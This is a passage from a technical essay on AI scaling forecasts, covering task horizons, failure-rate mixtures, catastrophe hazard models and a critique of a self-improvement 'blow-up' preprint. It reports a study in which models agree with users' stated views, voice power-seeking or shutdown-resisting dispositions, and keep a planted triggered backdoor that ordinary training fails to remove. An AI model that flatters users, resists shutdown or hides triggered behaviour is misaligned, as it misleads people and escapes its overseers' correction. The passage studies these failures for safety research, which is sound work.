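where κ is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since Y and compute both grew at constant rates, κ must also have been constant, and F must have been a power law over this range.

The model assumes that only compute limits research, so it excludes growth driven by AI systems that replace human researchers. Adding researchers to the model changes the forecast little. Halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

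A more serious objection is that the growth rates of two exponential trends over the same years have a constant ratio whether or not one trend causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a relationship within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On log-log axes, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation left after each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The slope, κ, was about 0.45 after a correction for unbalanced training. The researchers consider this supportive but not decisive, partly because the largest models' horizons fell somewhat below the line.

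They then combined the model with OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows after about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with continuing the trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, half completed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% completed | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, half completed | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, half completed, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

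More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. The last row uses a curve that bends downwards, which fitted the two families slightly better than a straight line. The bend is barely visible in the data but adds five years to the forecast.

### Why horizons grow faster than losses fall

In the step-failure model, the horizon has the same exponent as the failure rate. But the measured exponents are far apart.

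| Quantity | Size of the exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| Excess loss with balanced growth, refitted Chinchilla constants | 0.18 |
| Horizon with fixed algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues | 0.45 |
| Horizon with algorithms that improve as compute grows, Whitfill and colleagues | 0.89 |

Part of the gap comes from how compute is measured. The last row relates the horizon to physical compute, which is also used to run the experiments that improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so algorithmic progress almost doubles the exponent, to 0.89. The exponent for effective compute, which already includes better algorithms, is 0.45.

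The exponent for the horizon is still about 2.5 times the exponent for the loss. If both are right, q is about 2.5, and halving the excess loss makes the horizon nearly six times as long.

The average loss may be a poor measure of step failures. Most tokens have little effect on whether a task succeeds, and the loss on the few decisive ones could fall faster than the average. Redundancy would also make step failures fall faster. If a step fails only when two or three independent things go wrong at once, its failure rate falls as the square or cube of the underlying error rate. Agents also check their work and repair mistakes, and may get better at this with scale. The step-failure model rules out such repairs.

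Measurement error could also explain some of the gap. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons of the Qwen models from benchmark scores and measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. A higher fitted floor would also raise the loss exponent and so reduce q. But a failure rate that rises within tasks would make q harder to explain, because it pushes the predicted horizon exponent below the loss exponent. The value of 2.5 comes from two model families and one loss formula, so it is hard to justify using it for other tasks or far beyond the measured range.

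### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's earlier forecast, the Direct Approach of 2023, also used excess loss but needed no list of tasks. It used the loss to estimate how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI reasoned that if the judge would need at least as much text as a scientific paper contains, the model could probably do the kind of work that such papers report. Epoch AI would count such a model as transformative, meaning that its wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

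If the floor is the true entropy of the text, the excess loss e is the average log-likelihood ratio per token, on human writing, in favour of a human author over the model. An ideal judge who adds up this evidence needs about 4.6/e tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, which is 4.6 nats. The length of convincing text is therefore inversely proportional to e, as in the step-failure model, and grows as z^ρ.

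Human judges are slower than ideal ones. Epoch AI polled its staff for a "slowdown factor" and got a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The same method gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length. At the geometric mean of those endpoints, about 21,000 tokens, a slowdown factor of 53 implies that an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. The excess loss must then be about 0.012 nats.

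Because the index is small, the required compute is very sensitive to these guesses. Reaching an excess of 0.012 nats takes around 2×10³² operations with the original Chinchilla constants, and around 10³⁰ with the constants later refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. Under the original constants, using the 85th percentile of the slowdown factor instead of the 15th divides the requirement by about 3.5 billion. The compute estimate therefore depends mostly on a poll about how quickly people notice machine-written text.

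Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper bound, because automating research may take less compute than closely imitating human writing. It therefore shifted the distribution towards lower amounts of compute. It also noted that the scaling law came from internet text, not scientific writing. Epoch AI then added projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, which gave a median forecast of 2029 for transformative AI, with 10% of the probability before 2025 and 10% after 2084. It did not present this forecast as its overall view.

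### Predicting scores from loss

Comparing losses with benchmark scores tests the second function more directly. Whitfill and colleagues did this indirectly when they corrected for unbalanced training. All the Llama models were trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. They calculated each model's loss with the Chinchilla formula, then replaced the model's actual compute with the amount a balanced run would need to reach that loss. The share of variation explained by a single slope rose from 90.6% to 94.9%.

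The improvement suggests that loss contains information about capability that raw compute lacks. But the losses were calculated rather than measured, and both families had the same kind of architecture. The result also allows each family a different starting level on each benchmark, so it describes how scores change with scale within a family. It does not show that models from different developers with equal losses would have equal scores.

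Scores can also change abruptly when the underlying error changes smoothly. If a question takes ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90% and then 95% raises the score from 11% to 35% and then 60%. A researcher who had tested only models below 80% might have concluded that the ability was missing. Predicting such a score from the loss requires knowing how many steps the question takes and how the loss relates to step accuracy.

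Failure rates can also change in different directions as models grow. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested the Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of unwanted answer. The share of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, while the share of answers that agreed with a view the user had just stated rose from 61% to 96%. On questions about dispositions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the share of risky answers stayed between 37% and 48% with no clear trend. Larger models in a family normally have lower losses, so no single increasing or decreasing function of the loss could describe all three rates. The rise in agreement is perhaps not surprising, because people's answers tend to match the opinions they have expressed, and a model that predicts text well should reproduce that pattern.

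### Averages over several kinds of failure

Even a true failure rate can mislead if it combines failures that shrink at different speeds. Suppose 90% of a system's failures at z = 1 are of a common kind that falls as z^(−0.5), while the other 10% fall only as z^(−0.1). With the total at z = 1 set to 1,

e(z) = 0.9·z^(−0.5) + 0.1·z^(−0.1).

The table compares this curve with a projection that continues its initial slope.

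| Effective compute z | Total failures | Share of the slow kind | Local exponent | Projection from the initial slope | Actual total divided by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.153 | 41% | 0.34 | 0.120 | 1.3 |
| 10⁴ | 0.0488 | 82% | 0.17 | 0.0145 | 3.4 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0260 | 97% | 0.11 | 0.00174 | 15 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0159 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.00021 | 76 |

The projection is off by 27% at z = 100, which could be mistaken for noise, but at z = 10⁸ it is too low by a factor of 76. If the projected and actual values at z = 10⁸ were failure rates per step, the projected task length at which half of attempts succeed would be about 3,300 steps, and the actual length would be about 43.

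The total also doesn't show which failures remain. It falls 63-fold over the whole range, while the slow kind falls only 6-fold. If the slow kind were the harmful kind, someone who tracked only the total would overestimate the improvement in safety about tenfold.

Canale proves a general version of this result for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients. The local slope on log-log axes is the average of the powers, weighted by each component's current share of the total. As scale increases, the components with higher powers gain weight, and the slope rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the powers per unit of the logarithm of scale. In the example the powers are −0.5 and −0.1, so the slope starts at −0.46 and initially rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4², or 0.0144, per unit of ln z. It changes fastest where the two kinds are equally common, around z = 240.

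Since the variance cannot be negative, the log-log curve can only bend upwards, and a straight line fitted to small models will always predict too few failures for large ones. The theorem holds only if every component is an exact power law with a positive coefficient. Failures that disappear above some scale would make the projection too pessimistic. Failures that first appear in highly capable models would make it even more optimistic than the theorem implies, because the fitted data would not include them.

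### The effort of correcting failures

Canale mainly studies the effort needed to correct failures, which does not necessarily rise and fall with how often they occur. He models the effort needed to reduce each kind of failure to a fixed target rate as a·N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to N, correction takes up a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. With several kinds of failure to correct, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates the total effort, just as the slowest component dominates the failure rate.

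Canale measured α with a preregistered method. He trained small add-on components for the Qwen2.5 models, using the same recipe at every size, and counted the training examples needed to meet the target failure rate at two consecutive checks without losing more than 2 points on a general knowledge test. The targets were at most 10% false answers, 5% risky dispositions and 55% agreement with the user, where 50% is the reference level.

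| Failure | Exponent for training compute | Interval, adjusted for five analyses |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreement with the user's view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |

Under the preregistered rule, the first two exponents count as below 1 and the others as undetermined. Larger untrained models agreed with the user more often, but correcting this did not clearly take more examples. The frequency of a failure is therefore a poor guide to how many examples are needed to remove it.

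The last row illustrates that ordinary training does little about failures that never show up in the training data. Canale planted a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every model size. When the examples did not include it, the behaviour survived 4,096 of them in four of the five models, and he could not estimate an exponent.

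Several findings weaken the two favourable results. The local slopes rose with size, as they would for a mixture. Among the models with 7 billion parameters or more, the exponent for false answers was 0.63 (interval 0.07 to 1.19). The largest models also started close to the target of 10% false answers. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own initial rate, the estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and became undetermined. The first figure differs from the table because this comparison stopped each run at the first check that met the target. In a replication on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, both exponents were again below 1, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

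The tests used questions with two possible answers, and the measured correction effort excluded finding the failures and checking the corrections. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. His measurements show that correction effort can have its own exponent, which differs between kinds of failure, but they are too imprecise and too narrow to extrapolate.

### Failures too rare to appear in an evaluation

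Some failures are so rare that an ordinary evaluation would not find them. An evaluator needs about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in a million answers. A deployed system may produce that many in a short time.

Researchers can learn more from a small evaluation by estimating each query's probability of producing a bad answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was bad. Most queries have a tiny probability, but a few have a much higher one, and these matter most in deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, gives formulas for extrapolating the upper tail of these probabilities beyond the sample.

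*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests this approach on queries about 19 substances, where the behaviour is an answer containing particular keywords. It uses evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the share of later queries whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds a threshold between 10% and 90%. The tests cover only cases where this share is smaller than one divided by the number of evaluation queries, so an evaluation would often contain no such query. Forecasts based on a Gumbel tail, a standard form in extreme value theory, were accurate across these settings. Those based on a log-normal distribution were far too low because a moderate error in the most extreme values led to a very large error in their frequency.

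*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses estimated probabilities for individual queries in a similar way. If G(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − G(τ)^n. If one query in 10,000 exceeds τ, this chance is 9.5% after 1,000 queries and more than 99.99% after 100,000. The paper tests its forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the total for evaluation and treating the rest as deployment. Real users' queries could differ from the evaluation queries much more than these paraphrases do.

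Both methods extrapolate from few queries to many for a fixed model, whereas a learning curve extrapolates from small models to large ones. To predict rare failures of a future model, we would need to know how the whole tail changes with effective compute, because the tail can get thinner or fatter as average loss falls. Repeating the tail estimate on models of several sizes would provide evidence, but extrapolating the results to larger models would involve the same difficulties as extrapolating the loss curve.

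### Hazard models of catastrophe

Nobody can fit the probability of a catastrophe to past catastrophes of this kind, because none has happened. Economists have instead built models from assumptions about what makes the danger rise or fall. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a permanent loss of human control over AI. Capability F runs from 0, when an AI system can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it surpasses top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe per month, if none has happened yet, is

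[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of operating a system with capability F, and it accumulates over time. The second is the danger of moving to a more capable system, and it depends on how far capability advances. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from both sources. If H is the sum of the monthly hazards over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

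Safety knowledge grows at the rate σ·y(s), where s is the share of a developer's compute devoted to safety research and

y(s) = ½ + ½·(s/s₀)^½, with s₀ = 5%.

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows as the square root of the share of compute dedicated to learning. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth. Gan assumes the square root to model diminishing returns and does not fit it to data.

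The remaining inputs are judgments too, many of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. In that example, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan set σ, the productivity of safety research, to 0.086 per month so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that probability to 40%. At that value, a year of ordinary safety research reduces every later hazard by 64%.

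In the main scenario, customers may lose 11.5% of the computing services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, and that compute goes to safety research. Spread evenly, it raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Shifting it towards the beginning lowers the probability further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the period. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same early shift lowers it to 14%. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by nearly half. These results depend on judgments about the starting probability and the productivity of safety research, which are inputs to the model, and are not evidence for those judgments. Gan says that the numbers are not estimates.

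The assumed learning is fast compared with the curves fitted to losses. At the usual 5% share, the factor e^(−S) shrinks exponentially over time. Because compute in the scenario doubles every six months, the same decline would look like a power law in total compute with an exponent of about 0.75, whereas the refitted exponent for language model loss is 0.18. There is no reason why safety knowledge and prediction error should improve at the same rate, but that also means a scaling law for loss cannot support the value of σ.

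Expected risk does not appear in Gan's equations. A falling loss could enter them through capability, which moves the system towards higher values of F. Higher values are more dangerous in the scenario, so better prediction alone would increase the hazard. As effective compute grows, the hazard could rise or fall depending on whether safety knowledge builds up faster than the danger it has to offset, and the learning curve provides neither rate.

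In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks when a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard is about 57 times the limit, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the promise is impossible to keep if productivity is less than 0.57 of the assumed value. One policy starts by devoting all compute to safety research and then develops the system at the usual pace. By then total compute has grown, so development takes a smaller share of it and the rest goes to safety research. This policy needs somewhat higher productivity than the minimum, and at the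 lowest productivity for which it works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

The required productivity depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If the exponent were 0.2 instead of 0.5, devoting all compute to safety research would speed up learning 1.4-fold rather than 2.7-fold. At the same σ, the 5.8 halvings would then take about 33 months, and no policy could meet the deadline.

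## The curve inside a model of self-improving AI

Jafari and colleagues, unlike Gan, include the learning curve in their model and use it to test whether self-improvement could make capability infinite in finite time. Any real system would reach some limit first, so an infinite result is best read as growth that would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

### Growth that reaches infinity

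In the preprint's model, capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = Φ(I)·Ψ(Z),

where Z is effective compute, Ψ(Z) is roughly proportional to Z, and Φ(I) describes how existing capability affects the pace. Capability also acts through Z, because Z = C^α·D^β·η^γ and the efficiency of algorithms, η, depends on I. The preprint assumes that Φ and η vary regularly, with powers q and ξ. If computation and data stay fixed, dI/dt then grows roughly as I^p, with p = q + γξ. This p is the feedback elasticity, the percentage by which dI/dt rises when capability rises by 1%. Computation, data and energy add to it if they grow along with capability.

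The main theorem supposes that dI/dt ≥ a·I^p whenever capability is above some threshold, with a positive and p greater than 1. Dividing by I^p and integrating shows that a system starting above the threshold becomes infinitely capable no later than

T = I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p−1)).

For example, let dI/dt equal a·I^p exactly, with I = 1 today and a = 0.5 per year, so that capability starts out growing at 50% a year. Capability becomes infinite after 2 years if p = 2 and after 20 years if p = 1.1. If p = 1, it grows exponentially and is finite at every date. After 10 years, capability is about 1,000 if p = 1.1 and 150 if p = 1. After 19 years, it is about 10 trillion if p = 1.1 and 13,000 if p = 1.

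The theorem is correct for systems that start above the threshold. For systems that start below it, the calculation in the proof sketch still begins at the threshold. But the condition doesn't constrain growth below the threshold, so such a system might never reach it.

A companion theorem gives a condition that rules out blow-up. Suppose dI/dt ≤ a(t)·φ(I), where a(t) stays bounded over any finite period. When a(t) = 1, the time capability takes to grow from I₀ to infinity is at least the integral of 1/φ(I) over that range. If this integral is infinite (the Osgood condition), capability cannot become infinite in finite time. Growth proportional to I meets the condition because the integral of 1/I is log I, which grows without bound.

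Growth proportional to I·log I also meets the condition, although its elasticity, 1 + 1/log I, is always above 1. Growth proportional to I·(log I)² has an elasticity of 1 + 2/log I and blows up. At I = 1,000,000 these elasticities are 1.07 and 1.14, and both tend to 1. Whether growth blows up here depends on the slowly varying factor, as with a learning curve whose index is zero. An elasticity that always exceeds 1.1 therefore guarantees a blow-up, but one that is only known to exceed 1 does not.

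In one worked case, the preprint concludes that capability stays finite if p ≤ 1, even though a(t) does not stay bounded, as that result requires. Capital becomes infinite at a finite date in this case, and the preprint takes the integral of a(t) up to that date to be infinite. If dI/dt ≥ a(t)·I, the logarithm of capability rises by at least that integral, so capability becomes infinite too. The preprint's more detailed account of financing would prevent this, since it limits capital to exponential growth.

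Jafari and colleagues also derive ceilings from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so at room temperature a gigawatt can erase at most about 3.5×10²⁹ bits a second. Multiplying this rate by the most capability that one erased bit can add gives an upper limit on Ψ(Z). They don't estimate the maximum gain per bit, which would have to hold for every future algorithm. A power cap prevents a blow-up only if Φ also meets Osgood's condition. Φ(I) = I² doesn't meet it, so in that case the theorem doesn't rule out a blow-up, however low the cap.

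### A missing power of Z

The preprint adds the learning curve to the model in a short derivation, which concludes that diminishing returns multiply the exponents α, β and γ by (1−ρ). The derivation first treats the marginal return as z^(−ρ−1) up to constant factors, a harmless simplification here. It then makes capability an increasing function of ℓ(z) − ℓ∞, which it calls the reduction in excess risk. But ℓ(z) − ℓ∞ is the excess risk that remains, so capability would fall as training continued. The intended quantity is presumably the reduction achieved so far.

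The next step is the chain rule. If κ(I) is the capability gained per unit of risk reduction, then

dI/dt = κ(I)·m(Z)·dZ/dt,

and substituting the marginal return gives κ(I)·Z^(−ρ−1)·dZ/dt. The preprint has κ(I)·Z^(−ρ)·dZ/dt, which is too large by a factor of Z. It then supposes that Z grows exponentially, so that dZ/dt is proportional to Z, and arrives at κ(I)·Z^(1−ρ). The correct result is κ(I)·Z^(−ρ).

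The mistake changes the sign of the exponent. With ρ = 0.15 and α = 1, the preprint's exponent on computation is 0.85 and the correct one is −0.15. If κ is constant, a hundredfold increase in computation makes capability grow 50 times as fast according to the preprint, but half as fast according to the chain rule.

The worked example with a floor of 1.7 nats confirms the correction. The first tenfold increase in effective compute lowered the risk by 0.088 nats and the second by 0.062, which is 10^(−0.15) times the first reduction. Under the preprint's formula, the second reduction would have been 10^0.85 times the first, or about 7 times. That would be 0.62 nats, twice the initial excess over the floor.

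Two other readings would make the printed exponent correct, but neither works. Z could grow in proportion to its own square, which would restore the missing factor. But Z would then become infinite in finite time by itself, so this reading assumes the outcome the model is supposed to test. Or the marginal return could have power −ρ instead of −ρ−1, which might explain why the preprint caps ρ at 1, since 1−ρ would otherwise be negative. But for any ρ below 1, such a curve would lower expected risk without limit, which is impossible.

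A change of units gives an independent check on the derivation. Replacing Z with Z^k changes ρ to ρ/k and α to kα without changing any measured loss. Z^k grows exponentially if Z does, so the derivation's assumptions hold for every k and its answer should not depend on k.

| Convention | ρ | α | Preprint's exponent, (1−ρ)α | Corrected exponent, −ρα |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √Z | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
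| Z | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Z² | 0.075 | 2 | 1.85 | −0.15 |

The preprint's exponent could be below or well above 1 for the same set of training runs, depending on a choice that has no physical meaning.

The growth equation also doesn't match the learning curve. In the growth equation, capability keeps rising as long as Z is positive. On a learning curve, the level of Z determines the risk, so capability rises only while Z rises. One could reconcile them by treating Z as effort per year and the curve's horizontal axis as the total effort so far. If yearly effort grows exponentially, the total is eventually proportional to it, and the exponent is again −ρ. If yearly effort is constant, the total grows in proportion to time t, and the speed of improvement falls as t^(−ρ−1).

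### A lower bound that does not bound the slope

Jafari and colleagues then try to tighten the preprint's exponents with learning theory. They start from a minimax lower bound of c·N^(−r) on the excess risk after N examples and infer that the marginal return is at most a constant times N^(−r−1).

The inference fails for an excess risk of N^(−r/2). This curve satisfies the bound because it lies above N^(−r), but its marginal return is (r/2)·N^(−r/2−1), which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of N^(−r−1). With r = 0.5 and a million examples, its marginal return is about 16 times that of N^(−r). A lower bound on excess risk means that at least a certain amount remains to be learned, which leaves room for larger gains later.

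An upper bound on the excess risk e(N) would be enough to bound the marginal return m(N), provided that returns diminish steadily. The risk then falls by at least (N/2)·m(N) between N/2 and N examples, and it cannot fall by more than e(N/2). So m(N) ≤ 2e(N/2)/N, and if e(N) is at most c·N^(−r), then m(N) is at most a constant times N^(−r−1).

The resulting limit on the data exponent appears in the preprint in two versions, (1−ρ)·min{β, β−r} and (1−ρ)·max{0, β−r}. With β = 0.3, r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.15, the first equals −0.17 and the second equals 0. Both also contain the mistaken factor of (1−ρ), so both would still be wrong if the inference about the slope were corrected.

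### A capability measure with a ceiling

None of this matters for a blow-up if capability cannot become infinite in the first place, and on the preprint's own scale it usually can't. The preprint takes the logarithm of each benchmark loss divided by its floor, averages over the benchmarks with fixed weights, and reverses the sign. It then shifts the scale so that capability is zero at a reference date. The shift cancels the floors, which leaves

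I = Σ w·log(L_ref/L),

where L is the current loss on a benchmark, L_ref is its loss at the reference date and w is its weight.

This measure of capability is bounded above whenever the losses have positive floors. In the worked example, with a reference loss of 2.0 nats and a floor of 1.7, capability cannot exceed log(2.0/1.7), or 0.163. At z = 100 it is 0.078, nearly half the maximum. The theorem's condition concerns arbitrarily large values of I, which this scale does not reach. The preprint also counts an infinite growth rate at a finite capability as a singularity. That could still happen, but only if Z became infinite in finite time.

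Setting capability to zero at the reference date causes another problem. The preprint states that multiplying capability by a constant, or adding one to it, leaves the elasticity unchanged, but adding a constant does change it. Suppose a quantity J starts at 1 and grows at rate J^1.5, so that it blows up in finite time. If capability is defined as J − 1, so that it starts at zero, the elasticity is 1.5·(J−1)/J. This is close to 0 at the start, 0.75 when J has doubled, and above 1 only once J has more than tripled. A developer who tested whether the elasticity exceeds 1 would classify the system as safe during the period when intervention is easiest.

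### The same progress on other scales

A blow-up requires a capability measure without an upper limit, and many such measures can be defined from excess risk e. One is I = −log e, for which dI/dt is ρ times the growth rate of Z. This is exact for a power law and holds in the limit for any other regularly varying curve with a positive index. Another measure is I = e^(−s) for some positive s, for which the chain rule gives dI/dt = ρs·I·(growth rate of Z).

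The following comparison assumes that ρ = 0.15 and that Z grows tenfold every year.

| Capability measure | How it grows | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| The preprint's, in the worked example | Approaches 0.163 | Negative |
| −log e | Rises by 0.35 a year | 0 |
| 1/e | Rises by 41% a year | 1 |
| exp(1/e) | Faster than exponentially, but finite at every date | Above 1, tending to 1 |

All four rows describe the same training runs and losses, so whether the elasticity exceeds 1 depends entirely on how a researcher expresses those losses as capability. The choice among the three unbounded measures doesn't affect whether there is a blow-up, because each becomes infinite only if Z does. The elasticity is informative only if there is a reason to prefer one measure.

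Measuring capability as 1/e also shows how the mistaken factor affects the preprint's test. On this scale κ(I) = I², so q = 2. Suppose that only computation grows, and α = 1. Capability is then proportional to C^0.15, so computation rises by 6.7% for each 1% rise in capability. The preprint's rule gives a total elasticity of 2 + 0.85 × 6.7, or 7.7, which predicts a rapid blow-up. The corrected exponent gives 2 − 0.15 × 6.7 = 1, which matches the exponential growth in the table.

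The preprint also reverses the role of ρ. For a given growth rate of Z, a smaller ρ means slower progress, and even at ρ = 0 the marginal return falls roughly as 1/z. In the preprint, a smaller ρ instead means a larger exponent and faster growth, with no diminishing returns when ρ = 0.

It is unclear which measure would suit systems beyond the human range. Redwood Research speculates that once AI systems match top human professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute would bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in quality that it describes in two ways. One is a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from 200th best in a profession to 10th. The other is a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability, an estimate based partly on exams where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective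 compute.

These descriptions are similar within the human range but soon diverge above it. If a system equals the best of two million people, about five standard deviations above the median, and its effective compute increases a millionfold, it would then equal the best of about 10¹⁴ people by rank, or of more than 10³³ by standard deviations, assuming a normal distribution. The post's preferred measure above the human range is standard deviations, partly because Go programs improved far beyond the best humans, but it suggests that rank may be more accurate near the top of the human range. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, capability rises linearly and has an elasticity of 0 when measured in standard deviations, but rises exponentially and has an elasticity of 1 when measured by rank.

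### What can still be used

The comparison theorems hold for any capability measure that meets their conditions, whether or not the learning curve varies regularly. The preprint's fallback uses the highest and lowest elasticity in each interval of the data. These bounds cannot establish a blow-up from a finite set of intervals, but they do limit how long capability takes to rise from one level to another. Suppose dI/dt is 0.5 per year at I = 1, and the elasticity stays between 0.9 and 1.2 up to I = 10. Integrating the two extremes shows that the tenfold increase takes between 3.7 and 5.2 years, an estimate an operator could use without assuming anything about growth beyond I = 10.

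Jafari and colleagues are also right to ask for conditions people can check against data. They recommend estimating the elasticity on two separate sets of benchmarks and investigating any disagreement, which could expose an arbitrary choice of scale. They want the records to include failed training runs and retired hardware, and they correct for measurement noise, which tends to flatten estimated slopes.

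The tests need correcting. The total elasticity depends on the percentage increase in computation when capability rises by 1%, but the preprint later substitutes the percentage increase when capital rises by 1%. It shows that the increase from capital is at most 1% in the long run. The increase from capability has no such limit, and was 6.7% in the example with 1/e.

Noisy data make this test easier to pass, as they do the preprint's check for regular variation. This is because the preprint counts a failure to find an elasticity above 1, together with the physical ceilings, as certifying that a blow-up will not happen. A useful test would need many measurements. Suppose that, over the period studied, the standard deviation is 0.3 for the logarithm of the growth rate and 0.5 for the logarithm of capability. By the preprint's sample-size formula, detecting an elasticity of 1.1 with 80% probability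 at the 5% significance level then takes about 220 independent measurements, or 18 years of monthly ones. A safer rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 1.

### Diminishing returns to AI research

Economists usually place the diminishing returns elsewhere, in the research that improves the algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They ask whether there would be self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of A would rise as A rises, with human labour and physical compute held fixed. This condition is weaker than a blow-up. For example, if I grows at a speed proportional to I·log I, its proportional growth rate keeps rising, but I does not become infinite in finite time.

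Their condition is easiest to derive with constant exponents, although they do not require them. Suppose, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, that dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β)·R^λ, where R is total research effort. Suppose also that research effort grows as capability to the power u, and capability grows as A to the power v. Substituting gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1−β+λuv). The growth rate of A rises with A if this exponent is above 1, which means that

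(λ/β)·u·v > 1.

The product u·v does not depend on the capability scale. If we replace capability by its square, v doubles and u halves. The condition therefore avoids the problem that undermines the preprint's elasticity test.

This formula also shows how to include the learning curve in a model of self-improvement. If capability is e^(−s) and training compute is fixed, then v = ρs. A smaller ρ weakens the feedback, because each algorithmic improvement lowers the loss by less and so contributes less to further research.

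Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, which is valid if algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. They take both to be growing about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1, close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used. They measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase, so v = 6.5.

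The exponential is only a convention. If compute affects capability only through the loss, and ρ is the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, this measure would be roughly excess loss to the power −37. This extreme power is harmless because u changes to compensate.

With these values, acceleration requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

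Direct evidence about u is scarce. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a gain of about 9% per point compounds to the fourfold figure, and 9% is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Research effort should also rise by less than staff productivity, since it depends on compute as well as labour.

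The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The paper lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year but uses only the lowest in its calculation. The other rows below apply the same formula, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point | Strength of the feedback at 9% per point |
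|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

A value above 1 in the last column would mean self-sustaining acceleration. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress gives such a value, but only with a productivity gain that is probably too high. The return to research could also be lower than the table implies, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

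The figure for the latest models could also be far from the 9% average. If all of the gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Costs give another way to estimate u. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort by s%, where s is the fraction of the research budget spent on running AI systems. The paper models AI labour as the compute for running models multiplied by capability raised to some power, which older estimates put at 0.15 to 0.3. Then u is that power multiplied by s. If the power is 0.3, s would have to be about half for u to reach the threshold. At 0.15, u would fall just short even if the whole budget went to running AI systems. Nobody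 outside the companies knows the actual value of s.

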